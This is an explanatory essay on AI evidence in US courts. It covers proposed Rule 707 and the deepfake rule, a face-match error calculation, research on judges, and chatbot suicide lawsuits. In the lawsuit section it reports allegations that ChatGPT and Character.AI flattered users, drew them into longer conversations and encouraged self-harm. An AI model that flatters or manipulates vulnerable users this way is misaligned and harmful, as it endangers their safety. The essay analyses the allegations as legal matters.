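The judiciary published the first version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements whenever a witness giving the same evidence would have to, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that it held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated"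 was too broad.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of "artificial intelligence" |
| Reliability test | Rule 702's four requirements | The same four, written out in full |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required, except in "exceptional circumstances" |
| Advance notice | Not required | Reasonable notice to the other side |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a court accepts them without proof |

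The new definition of artificial intelligence, taken from a 2020 Act of Congress, covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" to meet objectives that people have set. A face-matching program should qualify. The Post Office's Horizon system, whose errors helped to convict hundreds of people, probably would not, because it mostly recorded transactions and did arithmetic. The older wording would have covered a system like Horizon more easily.

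The complaint about that wording was also weaker than it sounds. A till receipt is machine-generated, but the August version would not have applied to it, because a cashier who read one out in court would not be giving expert testimony. Judges would still have had to decide whether testimony about phone records, location data and much else counted as expert testimony.

The notice requirement would give a defence lawyer time to find an expert before trial. The lawyer's access to code and test records would still depend on the ordinary discovery rules. The expert requirement would bind both sides, so a defendant who wanted to use AI output would normally have to pay for an expert too.

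A party could also use an expert to persuade the judge before trial and then present the output to the jury without one. The committee acknowledges this in its draft note, the official commentary that would accompany the rule. The other side could call its own expert, but it would have nobody to cross-examine about how the program works.

### Results that nobody can explain

In late 2024, Judge Richard Sullivan, then a member of the committee, said the technology was reaching a point where "there's no witness who's able to explain how the machine can ...". Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* reports that Sullivan thought this ruled out the traditional Daubert analysis, though he did not think it made a machine unreliable.

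Under the draft note, by contrast, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering it has not shown the method to be reliable. That party can overcome this presumption by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by proving, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

Under the note, a judge could exclude or admit most machine-learning output, depending on how strict the judge is. Nobody can fully explain why a neural network matched two particular faces, which is a reason to exclude the match. But the network's maker can usually find an engineer to describe the training and a study with a low error rate, which is a reason to admit it.

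Evidence about a program's errors seems a better basis for deciding whether to admit its output than an explanation of how it works. Anyone could follow the arithmetic in Idaho's disability budget tool, but the amounts it used came from badly flawed data. An opaque program that independent researchers have tested thoroughly on similar cases may be worth putting before a jury even if its engineers cannot explain its results.

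On testing, the note is more demanding than many courts have been. It would have judges consider whether

- the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- someone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances;
- evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and they and the opposing party have access to it;
- the system's records allow someone to reproduce or audit the output;
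- the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the process works.

Judge Neff asked much the same question about similar circumstances when she excluded the STRmix result in Gissantaner's case. The appeal court accepted broader evidence and reversed her. The point about independent evaluators would be a problem for TrueAllele, because its creator helped write most of its peer-reviewed studies. However, prosecutors normally present DNA results through an expert, so Rule 707 would not apply to them. The committee wrote its most detailed guidance on AI for cases without an expert, so a judge hearing expert testimony could use it only by analogy.

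The note also doesn't specify how low a "low rate of error" has to be. No single figure would work, because an error rate that is excellent for one use of a program can make it nearly worthless for another.

### A face-recognition match, step by step

In the hypothetical case of the shop video, the program gave the defendant's photograph a score of 93. Suppose the company has a study in which pictures of two different people scored 93 or more once in every 10,000 comparisons. That sounds reassuring. But if the police database holds a million people who had nothing to do with the crime, the expected number of false matches is

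1,000,000 × (1 / 10,000) = 100.

Suppose also that the culprit is in the database, and that the program has a 90 per cent chance of giving him a score of at least 93. On average, a search would produce 0.9 correct matches and 100 false ones. Without other evidence, the chance that any one match is the culprit is 0.9 / 100.9, or just under 1 per cent, and it falls to zero if the culprit is not in the database.

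The same score would be much stronger evidence if the police had already suspected the defendant and compared the video only with his photograph, because an innocent man would then have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match. The printout might look the same in both cases.

The court therefore needs to know how many faces the program searched and how many other people scored 93 or more. If the defendant was one of about a hundred, the defence can ask why the police picked him. If he was the only one, the company's error rate is probably too high for this search, and the match is stronger evidence than calculated. Other facts can also rule out false matches. If the culprit must have lived in the city and only five of the hundred false matches did, the chance that a local match is the culprit rises to 0.9 / 5.9, about 15 per cent.

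Under Rule 707, the prosecutor would first have to show that the match would help the jury. A score of 93 alone would hardly help, because jurors may mistake it for a 93 per cent chance of guilt. An estimate of how many innocent people in the database would score as high would be far more useful.

The match must also rest on sufficient facts or data. This requirement covers the quality of the video frame and the database photograph, as well as the pictures the company used to train the program. A grainy frame from a ceiling camera may contain too little detail.

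To prove the method is reliable, the prosecutor would need the program's false-match rate at the cut-off the police used, from tests on similar images, preferably not run by the company itself. If each search covers a million innocent people, the program would need a false-match rate of one in 100 million comparisons to produce only one false match in every hundred searches. The judge should also ask how often the program misses the right person.

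The last requirement is that the police applied the method reliably in this search. The technician may have sharpened the frame, lowered the cut-off until a name appeared, or used a newer version of the program than the one in the study. An expert could find many of these mistakes from the logs and by repeating the search on the same version. Without the logs or a repeat search, the judge would mostly have to rely on the technician's account.

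Police could avoid all of these questions by using the match only as a lead. If a shop assistant then picks the defendant out of a line-up and testifies, the prosecutor may never need to offer the match as evidence, in which case Rule 707 would not apply. The program would still have shaped the case. It selects people who resemble the man in the video, so the shop assistant may be confirming only that the defendant looks like him.

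### Arguments over whether to have a rule

Commentators disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A few others saw no problem to solve and wanted to wait. Counting court rulings won't settle the disagreement, because a technician's evidence may not appear in a written opinion if the defence never objects.

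Lawyers' organisations are split over Rule 707. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because AI output often works like expert testimony, as its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains. The American Bar Association opposed it as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The new rule would add little if judges already applied Rule 702 to every technician who presents AI output. But Furman's committee doubts that Rule 702 clearly allows this, and a defendant should not have to depend on getting a judge who thinks it does.

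The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, supported the aims of the August version but warned that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence, since lawyers might read a rule about AI output offered without an expert as permission to leave the expert out. The redraft partly addresses this concern by normally requiring an expert. Some commentators wanted to require one in every case, while others said that unbiased validation tests could be enough.

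*Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), by a former chair of the Florida Bar's business law section, raises another objection, that AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. That may be true, but a jury can still treat a face recognition program's match like a human examiner's opinion, and the risk of error is at least as great.

A witness statement in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) objects to judging models and algorithms by "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" and urges the committee to write standards for machines, even if that takes longer. But AI evidence would then face one set of standards when an expert presents it and another when no expert does. The committee could avoid this by applying the machine standards in both situations, but it would have to reopen Rule 702.

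Courts could also start from the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove that it is true. Furman's committee thinks the rule probably does not apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. One could instead conclude that courts should exclude any statement nobody can test this way, but a ban would also keep out accurate results, and an exception for reliable ones would bring judges back to the questions in Rule 707.

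### Fake recordings and the rulings so far

The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, recordings or documents that someone has fabricated with AI and passed off as genuine. In these cases, the court may not know that an AI system was involved. Courts now apply the ordinary low standard for authentication, and testimony from someone who says a video is genuine will usually meet it.

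Under the draft, a party that calls a video a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the video is more likely than not authentic. Without the first requirement, a party could force its opponent to defend every genuine recording just by calling it fake.

Courts have already reached conflicting results under the existing rules. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, told members in May about a New York appeal court that excluded a video as a possible deepfake because it had not been sufficiently authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that the majority was making parties prove that their evidence was not fake. A federal court in the Eastern District of Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. Capra said the draft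 would change both results.

The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, thought the draft was not ready and the current rules were adequate, since courts had dealt with edited photographs for years. She also predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice of a deepfake challenge, because the notice could reveal their trial strategy. Another member pointed out that anyone who knowingly offers a deepfake is committing a crime, which should deter many people, though not someone who believes a fake is real.

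The draft's first step could be hard for a party with little money. Grossman told Thomson Reuters that automated detectors often fail and that even human experts can give only probabilities. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta warned in October 2026 about the difficulty deepfakes could cause US courts. Someone facing a convincing fake may know that the event never happened but have little except their own word to prove it. The committee thinks an amendment is unwarranted for now, partly because only fifteen judges in a federal survey had dealt with deepfake issues.

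### A rule that may never arrive

In May, the committee accepted that the redrafted Rule 707 would need a second round of public comment, but decided to consult technology experts and lawyers first. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing the prominent project", amid disputes over the burden on lawyers and how to define AI.

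Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the draft will still need approval from further judicial committees and the Supreme Court before it goes to Congress, which can block it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026) estimated that the earliest the rule could take effect was more than three years away. By then, the AI systems that parties bring to court will probably be very different from the ones the committee has studied.

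Local courts may not fill the gap. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Eastern District of Virginia has no standing orders on AI and is unlikely to adopt uniform rules before the national judiciary does. The firm advises lawyers there to raise problems with AI evidence early. That advice is sensible elsewhere too, because a judge who hears an objection before trial can still decide that a face match is in substance expert evidence, apply Rule 702 and require the prosecutor to call someone who can answer questions about it.

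## What judges know about AI, and what training changes

A judge who applies Rule 702 to a face-recognition match has to assess the company's test results. The judge must understand what an error rate is, and decide whether the tests resembled the search the police ran and whether something other than the faces could explain the scores. Since the Daubert ruling, researchers have studied how well judges handle such questions, though mostly with evidence from human experts rather than software.

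### Judges and error rates

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state judges about the Daubert factors. Only 4 per cent showed a clear understanding of error rates, and only 5 per cent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong. According to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, 91 per cent of the judges thought the gatekeeping role was appropriate for them, and 52 per cent felt that their education had prepared them for it.

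A judge who can't explain an error rate may still recognise an unsound one. In *Up to the courts*, Skene (2018) quotes a judge who asked an expert witness for his method's error rate. The witness said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. A conviction doesn't show that the expert was right, especially if the jury convicted because it believed him.

In *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, a later survey of state judges in six states, Jurs (2015) asked which Daubert factors helped them decide whether an expert was reliable. General acceptance ranked highest, with 96 per cent saying it helped, and error rate ranked lowest, with 70 per cent. Only 158 of the 996 judges he invited completed the survey, so the figures may be off, but Gatowski's judges had also given general acceptance the most weight. General acceptance is the easiest factor to apply without statistics.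 For an opaque system, though, the error rate is often the best evidence a court can get, and judges may not question a strange rate, such as the 1 in 146 trillion in Anderson's case.

### Spotting a flawed study

Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, tested whether judges notice bad research. Florida judges read about a psychologist who planned to testify in a workplace harassment case, based on her own study of whether sexually suggestive material changed how men behaved towards women at work. Some judges read about a sound version of the study. Others read about a version that lacked a control group, left room for the psychologist's expectations to influence the results, or had a confound, meaning a second difference between the groups that could explain the result.

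Only 17 per cent of the judges would have let her testify. Neither the quality of the study nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal affected their decisions. When the judges explained those decisions, they very rarely mentioned the study's flaws.

Confounds also occur in AI systems. Baker and Hobart describe one involving portable X-ray machines in a tuberculosis program. A judge who overlooks a confound in a short description of an experiment is unlikely to find one in a technical report on a neural network.

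Nineteen years later, Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera gave 111 judges and 95 lawyers a description of an expert who had tested someone's intelligence. They varied whether the test gave consistent results and whether the psychologist knew what result to expect. Palo Alto University reports that neither change affected the judges' rulings or their ratings of the science. Like the Florida judges, these judges did not separate good science from bad, though they admitted the evidence at high rates and the Florida judges had excluded most of it.

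Lawyers may not make up for this. In another study, 95 per cent of lawyers said they would try to exclude the harassment research, whichever version they had read, so a judge would learn little from their objections.

Cross-examination has a mixed record too. Kovera reviews the research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Good questioning helped mock jurors notice a missing control group, but not an unreliable test. Calling an opposing expert usually just made them doubt both experts, except when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain the flaws. These results weaken the appeal court's reasoning in Gissantaner's case, where it left most disputes about the testing of STRmix to cross-examination.

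The judges in these experiments read short summaries and had no full briefs or chance to question the expert. Real hearings should bring out more information, but a hearing on AI would involve much harder material than an intelligence test.

### The two surveys of 2026

More recent surveys have asked federal judges about their experience of AI, which is easier to measure than their understanding of it. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, asked judges whether anyone in their cases had challenged a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which requested the survey, published the results. Of the 931 judges who replied (45 per cent of those asked), 15 said yes, and 10 of them had seen only one such challenge in two years.

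Researchers could trace only four of the cases, and one turned out to involve a zoomed-in clip of genuine footage. In another, an informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government dropped that case without explaining why, and the court never ruled on whether the evidence was real. The details came out only when another court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

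Challenges may be rare because deepfakes are rare, or because nobody notices them. A judge who had unknowingly admitted a fake would have answered no. The survey also didn't cover genuine AI output, such as a facial recognition match to the wrong person.

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, asked a random sample of 502 federal judges about their use of AI, and 112 replied. Of those, about 62 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 per cent did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research. LawNext reports that 4.5 per cent used AI to "inform decisions" and 1.8 per cent, or about two judges, used it to "make decisions".

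Using an AI research assistant teaches a judge little about how to assess a DNA program. Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as AI. When the survey listed specific products, 38 per cent of judges said they never used any of them at work, yet 51 per cent said elsewhere that they did not use AI in their work. Some may have treated rare use as no use, or not thought of the AI features in a legal database as AI.

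Among respondents, 45.5 per cent said court administrators had not provided any training, and another 15.7 per cent weren't sure. Nearly three-quarters of those who remembered an offer had attended, or about 29 per cent of all respondents. Attendance was 40 per cent among magistrate judges but only 17 per cent among district judges, who preside over most federal trials and would usually decide whether a jury hears AI evidence.

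Random selection makes this survey better than one that relies on volunteers, but most of the selected judges did not reply. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. The margin of error is about nine percentage points for the whole group and larger for each type of judge.

### The manual on the judge's shelf

On 31 December 2025, the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies published the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a textbook for federal judges. It has new guides to computer science and AI, and the Center sends printed copies to the federal judiciary.

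Baker and Hobart, who wrote the AI guide, don't try to turn judges into engineers. Judges, they write, "need to know good questions to ask". They offer four sets:

- How is someone using the system, and did its designers intend that use?
- Does the judge or jury understand its strengths, limits and risks, such as bias?
- Is the output authentic, relevant and reliable, and does the law allow its use?
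- Did an algorithm, a person or both make any judicial decision, and did the court record this clearly enough for an appeal?

A record of that last kind would have helped in Loomis's appeal, where the justices had to take the sentencing judge's word.

The guide's questions should stay useful longer than its examples. The guide predicted that the field would change before it reached print, and its landmark for current machine learning is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. It also says that AlphaGo improved without training data, but that version first learned from records of human games, and only a later one taught itself from scratch. A judge who took that claim literally might be too quick to believe a company that says it has no training data to hand over.

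The guide may also influence judges through the lawyers who read it. Dellefave (2026), in *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI*, tells fellow litigators that discovery about algorithms, training data and possible bias will shape disputes over admitting AI evidence.

The manual has since drawn political opposition over a different chapter, its new guide to climate science. In late January 2026 more than two dozen Republican attorneys general demanded that the Center withdraw the chapter. About a week later the Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in one sentence that it had done so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). President Trump called for a review in July (Chmielewski, 2026, *Trump calls for review related to scientific manual used by judges*). In August the National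 Academy of Sciences removed the chapter from its own website while it arranged an independent review of how the chapter was developed, according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual*.

The AI guide is still in the manual. But the climate chapter was removed, even though the people who wrote it say it went through the same peer review as every other chapter. A company or official who dislikes what judges read about AI now has a precedent for trying to get the guide removed.

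Judges can also turn to shorter guides. *Artificial Intelligence, Trustworthiness, and Litigation* (Cwik, Grimm and colleagues, 2022) covers AI evidence and was written for the American Association for the Advancement of Science when few courts had ruled directly on whether to admit such evidence. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), by five state and federal judges and a professor, gives guidelines on how judges and their staff should use AI themselves. The two subjects are easy to confuse in a training programme, but a judge who has learned never to trust a chatbot's citations may still not know what to ask about a face-matching program.

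### Whether training improves rulings

Judges' later rulings are a better measure of whether a course works than attendance or satisfaction. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied the rulings of federal judges who had taken an economics course and found that they ruled more conservatively in economic cases afterwards. A course can therefore change what judges do, but this doesn't show whether the new rulings were more accurate, because nobody has a set of correct answers to compare them with.

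To illustrate the difference, suppose judges rule on 200 studies, 100 sound and 100 flawed. They should admit the sound ones and exclude the rest.

| | Sound studies admitted | Flawed studies admitted | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 80 | 80 | 100 of 200 |
| After a course that makes judges stricter | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 |
| After a course that makes judges more accurate | 80 | 50 | 130 of 200 |

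Both courses lead judges to exclude 30 more flawed studies, but the first also leads them to exclude 30 more sound ones. An evaluation that counted only the flawed studies would rate the two courses equally.

The Florida experiment offers some evidence on accuracy, because the researchers knew which studies were flawed. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and the study with the confound lower. But they were no better at judging studies flawed by a missing control group or an experimenter's expectations. The researchers compared judges who already had training with those who did not, instead of assigning it at random, so the trained judges may have differed in other ways, such as being more interested in science. Different ratings also don't necessarily lead to different rulings.

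A good experiment on teaching judges about AI would be fairly cheap. Court administrators could randomly choose which judges take a course first, then give all the judges the same invented case files, some with a serious flaw in the validation study. They could repeat the test a year later to see what the judges remembered. The course would be worth extending if judges who took it excluded more of the flawed evidence than the other judges did, without excluding more of the sound evidence.

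Such a course should probably spend less time on the history of AI than on a few calculations that judges can reuse, such as how many false matches to expect from a database search. Kovera, who testifies about eyewitnesses, once persuaded a judge to let her use slides to explain a similar point, that the share of line-ups containing a guilty suspect affects how common mistaken identifications are. Most people find this hard to grasp.

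Judges can also learn by checking AI on questions they have already answered. One judge told the Northwestern researchers about a law clerk who finished a legal memo and then asked an AI system to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake. Newer systems may do much better, but the same check would still work on them.

### Borrowing an expert

A judge who lacks technical expertise can appoint an expert under Rule 706 or ask for a tutorial on the technology before a hearing. The judge can also appoint a special master to handle a particular task, such as supervising a technical dispute over discovery.

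State judges rarely use independent experts or special masters. Among the 118 judges in Jurs's survey who had ruled on a challenge to an expert's reliability, nine had ever used an independent expert to help them decide one and four had used a special master, while 64 had questioned a witness themselves. These figures count judges who had used each method at least once, so the share of cases in which they used it must be smaller still. An earlier survey, from 1999, found that state judges were more likely than federal judges to appoint an expert but less likely to ask the parties to teach them about the field.

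Most judges also get little practice at assessing challenges to experts' reliability. Two-thirds of the judges in Jurs's survey said that parties raised such challenges in at most 5 per cent of cases with experts. A judge may not want to set up an unfamiliar procedure for a problem that comes up so rarely.

Money is another obstacle. Under Rule 706, public funds pay for a court-appointed expert in a criminal case, but in most civil cases the parties pay, in shares that the judge sets. The parties usually pay for special masters too. If a patient with little money sues over an AI diagnosis, the judge may have to charge the hospital or the software company most of the fee for an expert it did not want. A tutorial from the parties' own experts costs the court almost nothing, but each side will explain the technology in the way that helps its case.

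It is hard to find a neutral expert in a small field. The people who know a DNA program best have often built it, sold it, used it for the police or testified against it. Even an appointed expert with no financial interest in a method may favour it. The risk is greater if jurors learn the judge chose the expert, because they may assume the court endorses the expert's opinion. If the expert advises the judge in private, the parties cannot correct mistakes.

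The experts Judge Neff appointed in Gissantaner's case disagreed about STRmix, so she still had to choose between their views. The expert in CK's case against the Austrian credit agency had the more useful task of telling the court what CK would need in order to check the score, rather than deciding whether it was right. A judge with some training might ask for some of that material unprompted, but would still need someone to examine it.

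No expert can do much without records. Seema Misra's expert never saw Fujitsu's error logs, and a neutral expert given the same papers would probably have found no more.

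## Lawsuits over chatbot harm and the records companies must hand over

People who sue over a chatbot often start with better records than Seema Misra had, because the user's account may still hold the conversations. A judge can read these without understanding how a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces its words. The judge can also order the company to hand over safety tests, staff warnings and other users' conversations. These records can prove much of a case, but settling a few disputed points requires running the model.

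### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer was 14 when, in April 2023, he started using Character.AI, an app where people exchange messages with characters whose replies come from a language model. Over the next ten months he grew withdrawn and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with that character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Florida that October, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants were Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model and rehired the founders.

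In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Judge Anne Conway mostly refused the defendants' request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app was dangerous or had caused the death.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" count as speech, and she was not prepared to hold that they do at that early stage.

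The defendants also called the app a service. Strict product liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, does not normally cover services. Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products either. Conway ruled that the app was a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, but not where they arose from ideas expressed in it. Her examples of alleged defects were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms.

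That line is hard to draw when the product is a language model. An age check is separate from any conversation, but a character's stutter or its insistence that it is a real person exists only in the words the model generates. Conway still treated mannerisms as design, which seems right because the company could have trained or instructed the model to write differently.

Garcia also alleged that the defendants knew the risks. Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same two engineers, citing its safety policies, and some of its staff had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to the text. Emails and witnesses could prove or disprove the allegation without anyone inspecting the model.

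No jury heard that evidence. The defendants failed to get permission for an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 they agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. Other families can still cite Conway's ruling in their arguments, but it doesn't bind other courts.

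### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases joined to it

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to harm himself.

Other families and users followed. In November 2025 several of them asked for one judge to manage the California cases together. Their petition, attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lists the design choices they blame:

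- a memory that stores intimate details from earlier conversations;
- human mannerisms that suggest empathy;
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter users and affirm whatever they feel;
- replies that draw the user into further conversation;
- availability at any hour, which can crowd out other people.

The court agreed to coordinate twelve suits in February 2026. OpenAI supported the request and Raine's parents opposed it, perhaps because their case was among the first and had to wait for the others. The order froze all twelve suits and barred discovery motions until a new judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), sixteen months after Adam Raine's death.

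By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service.

OpenAI can also dispute what it could have known and what caused the harm. In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The obvious way to test the first claim would be to examine the gunman's conversations and any alerts they set off inside the company. A company can also argue that a user broke its rules or got around its safeguards in a way the company could not have foreseen. A court could use logs to check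 what the user did, and earlier complaints or tests to check whether the company had seen others do the same.

Two lawsuits over deaths in one household show how hard it can be to establish what a chatbot caused. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. A state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is about whether it contributed to the suicide. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal case because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The two courts may now read many of the same conversations and disagree about what those conversations caused.

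### What a plaintiff has to prove

A design-defect claim alleges that a product was too dangerous even though it worked as its maker intended. California courts have two tests. Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines framed their case this way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer alternative was feasible.

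California's version of the second test is unusually helpful to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The state's courts use the first test only for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI might gain little by arguing that ChatGPT is too complex for jurors to have expectations about, because it could then have to justify the design under the second test.

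A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company knew or should have known about a danger, did not tell people, and caused harm by not telling them. Under Florida law, someone who ignored a warning or already knew the risk cannot blame the harm on a missing warning. The defendants in Garcia's case objected that she had not claimed to habitually read software warnings. Conway thought it was enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

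Plaintiffs usually bring each of the two claims in two forms. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists each once as strict liability and once as negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The negligence versions depend more on what staff knew and when.

| What the plaintiff must show | Best evidence | Access to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is a product, or the company owed a duty of care | How the company built, marketed and distributed it | No |
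| What the user and the chatbot wrote | The full conversation log | No |
| The company knew of the risk, or should have | Safety tests, complaints, staff messages | No |
| A warning was missing and would have mattered | The screens the user saw, family testimony | No |
| A safer design was feasible | The company's tests of other versions, or new tests | Often |
| The design produced the harmful replies | Runs with and without the disputed feature | Yes |
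| The replies contributed to the death | Logs, medical records, witnesses | No |

Language models differ most from older products at the fifth and sixth steps. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) argues that the usual tests for a defect and a safer alternative fit these models badly. An engineer can point to a weak rung on a ladder and say how thick it should have been. But a developer who retrains a model to be less agreeable changes its replies to everyone, and some may get worse. A chatbot that ended every conversation mentioning death would also cut off someone writing a eulogy. The plaintiff has to show how often the alternative would prevent harm and how much less useful it would make the chatbot for other users. The company may already have those figures if it compared several versions before choosing which to release.

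A chat log can show things nobody could otherwise know, such as who first raised a subject. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father told KQED, for its *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. The suit alleges that ChatGPT introduced existential ideas unprompted, and anyone can check that by reading the messages in order. The word count is weaker evidence, because a student asking about Greek philosophy might see those words just as often. A court would need comparable conversations with other users to judge whether Mathias's were unusual.

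### The order for 20 million conversations

A New York court has already ordered OpenAI to produce other users' conversations, though in a copyright case. The New York Times sued the company in 2023 for using its articles to train language models, and other newspapers and authors have brought related claims. On 7 November 2025 Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the litigation, ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identifying information removed.

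OpenAI objected that this would still compromise its users' privacy. It wanted to search the logs and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. In December, Wang refused to reconsider, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order already covered the case. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she also wondered why OpenAI had de-identified all 20 million logs if it never meant to produce them.

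The whole sample lets the plaintiffs calculate how often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles. Suppose the sample is random and 2,000 of the 20 million conversations reproduce part of an article. That is one in 10,000, and chance would rarely move the count by more than about 90 either way. If OpenAI chose which conversations to hand over, the plaintiffs could not tell how many its searches had missed. Conversations with no copied text are also relevant because they show what people normally use ChatGPT for, which bears on OpenAI's defence of fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission.

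In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the company also had to hand over parts of its president's journal. With logs from before and after, an expert could estimate what the filter changed without knowing how the model works. Researchers made a similar comparison when they ran New York City's DNA program with and without one function. The ChatGPT comparison would be less reliable than the DNA one, because people may also have started asking different questions after the filter was installed.

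The same approach could help the families in California. A sample of conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts would show how often ChatGPT's replies encouraged those thoughts, and whether they did so more often after an upgrade. In the Shamblin case, one of the twelve, the parents of a 23-year-old blame an upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Evidence that a later safeguard reduced the rate would help show that a safer design was possible. But US courts often restrict the use of such evidence to prove that the earlier design was defective, so that companies are not punished for improving their products.

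Twenty million logs might still be too few to measure how often a rare kind of reply occurs. If it occurs in one conversation in a million, the sample would contain about 20 examples, but could easily contain 12 or 28 by chance. De-identified logs also cannot be matched to medical records, so a court could use them to estimate how often the replies were harmful, but not how often anyone came to harm.

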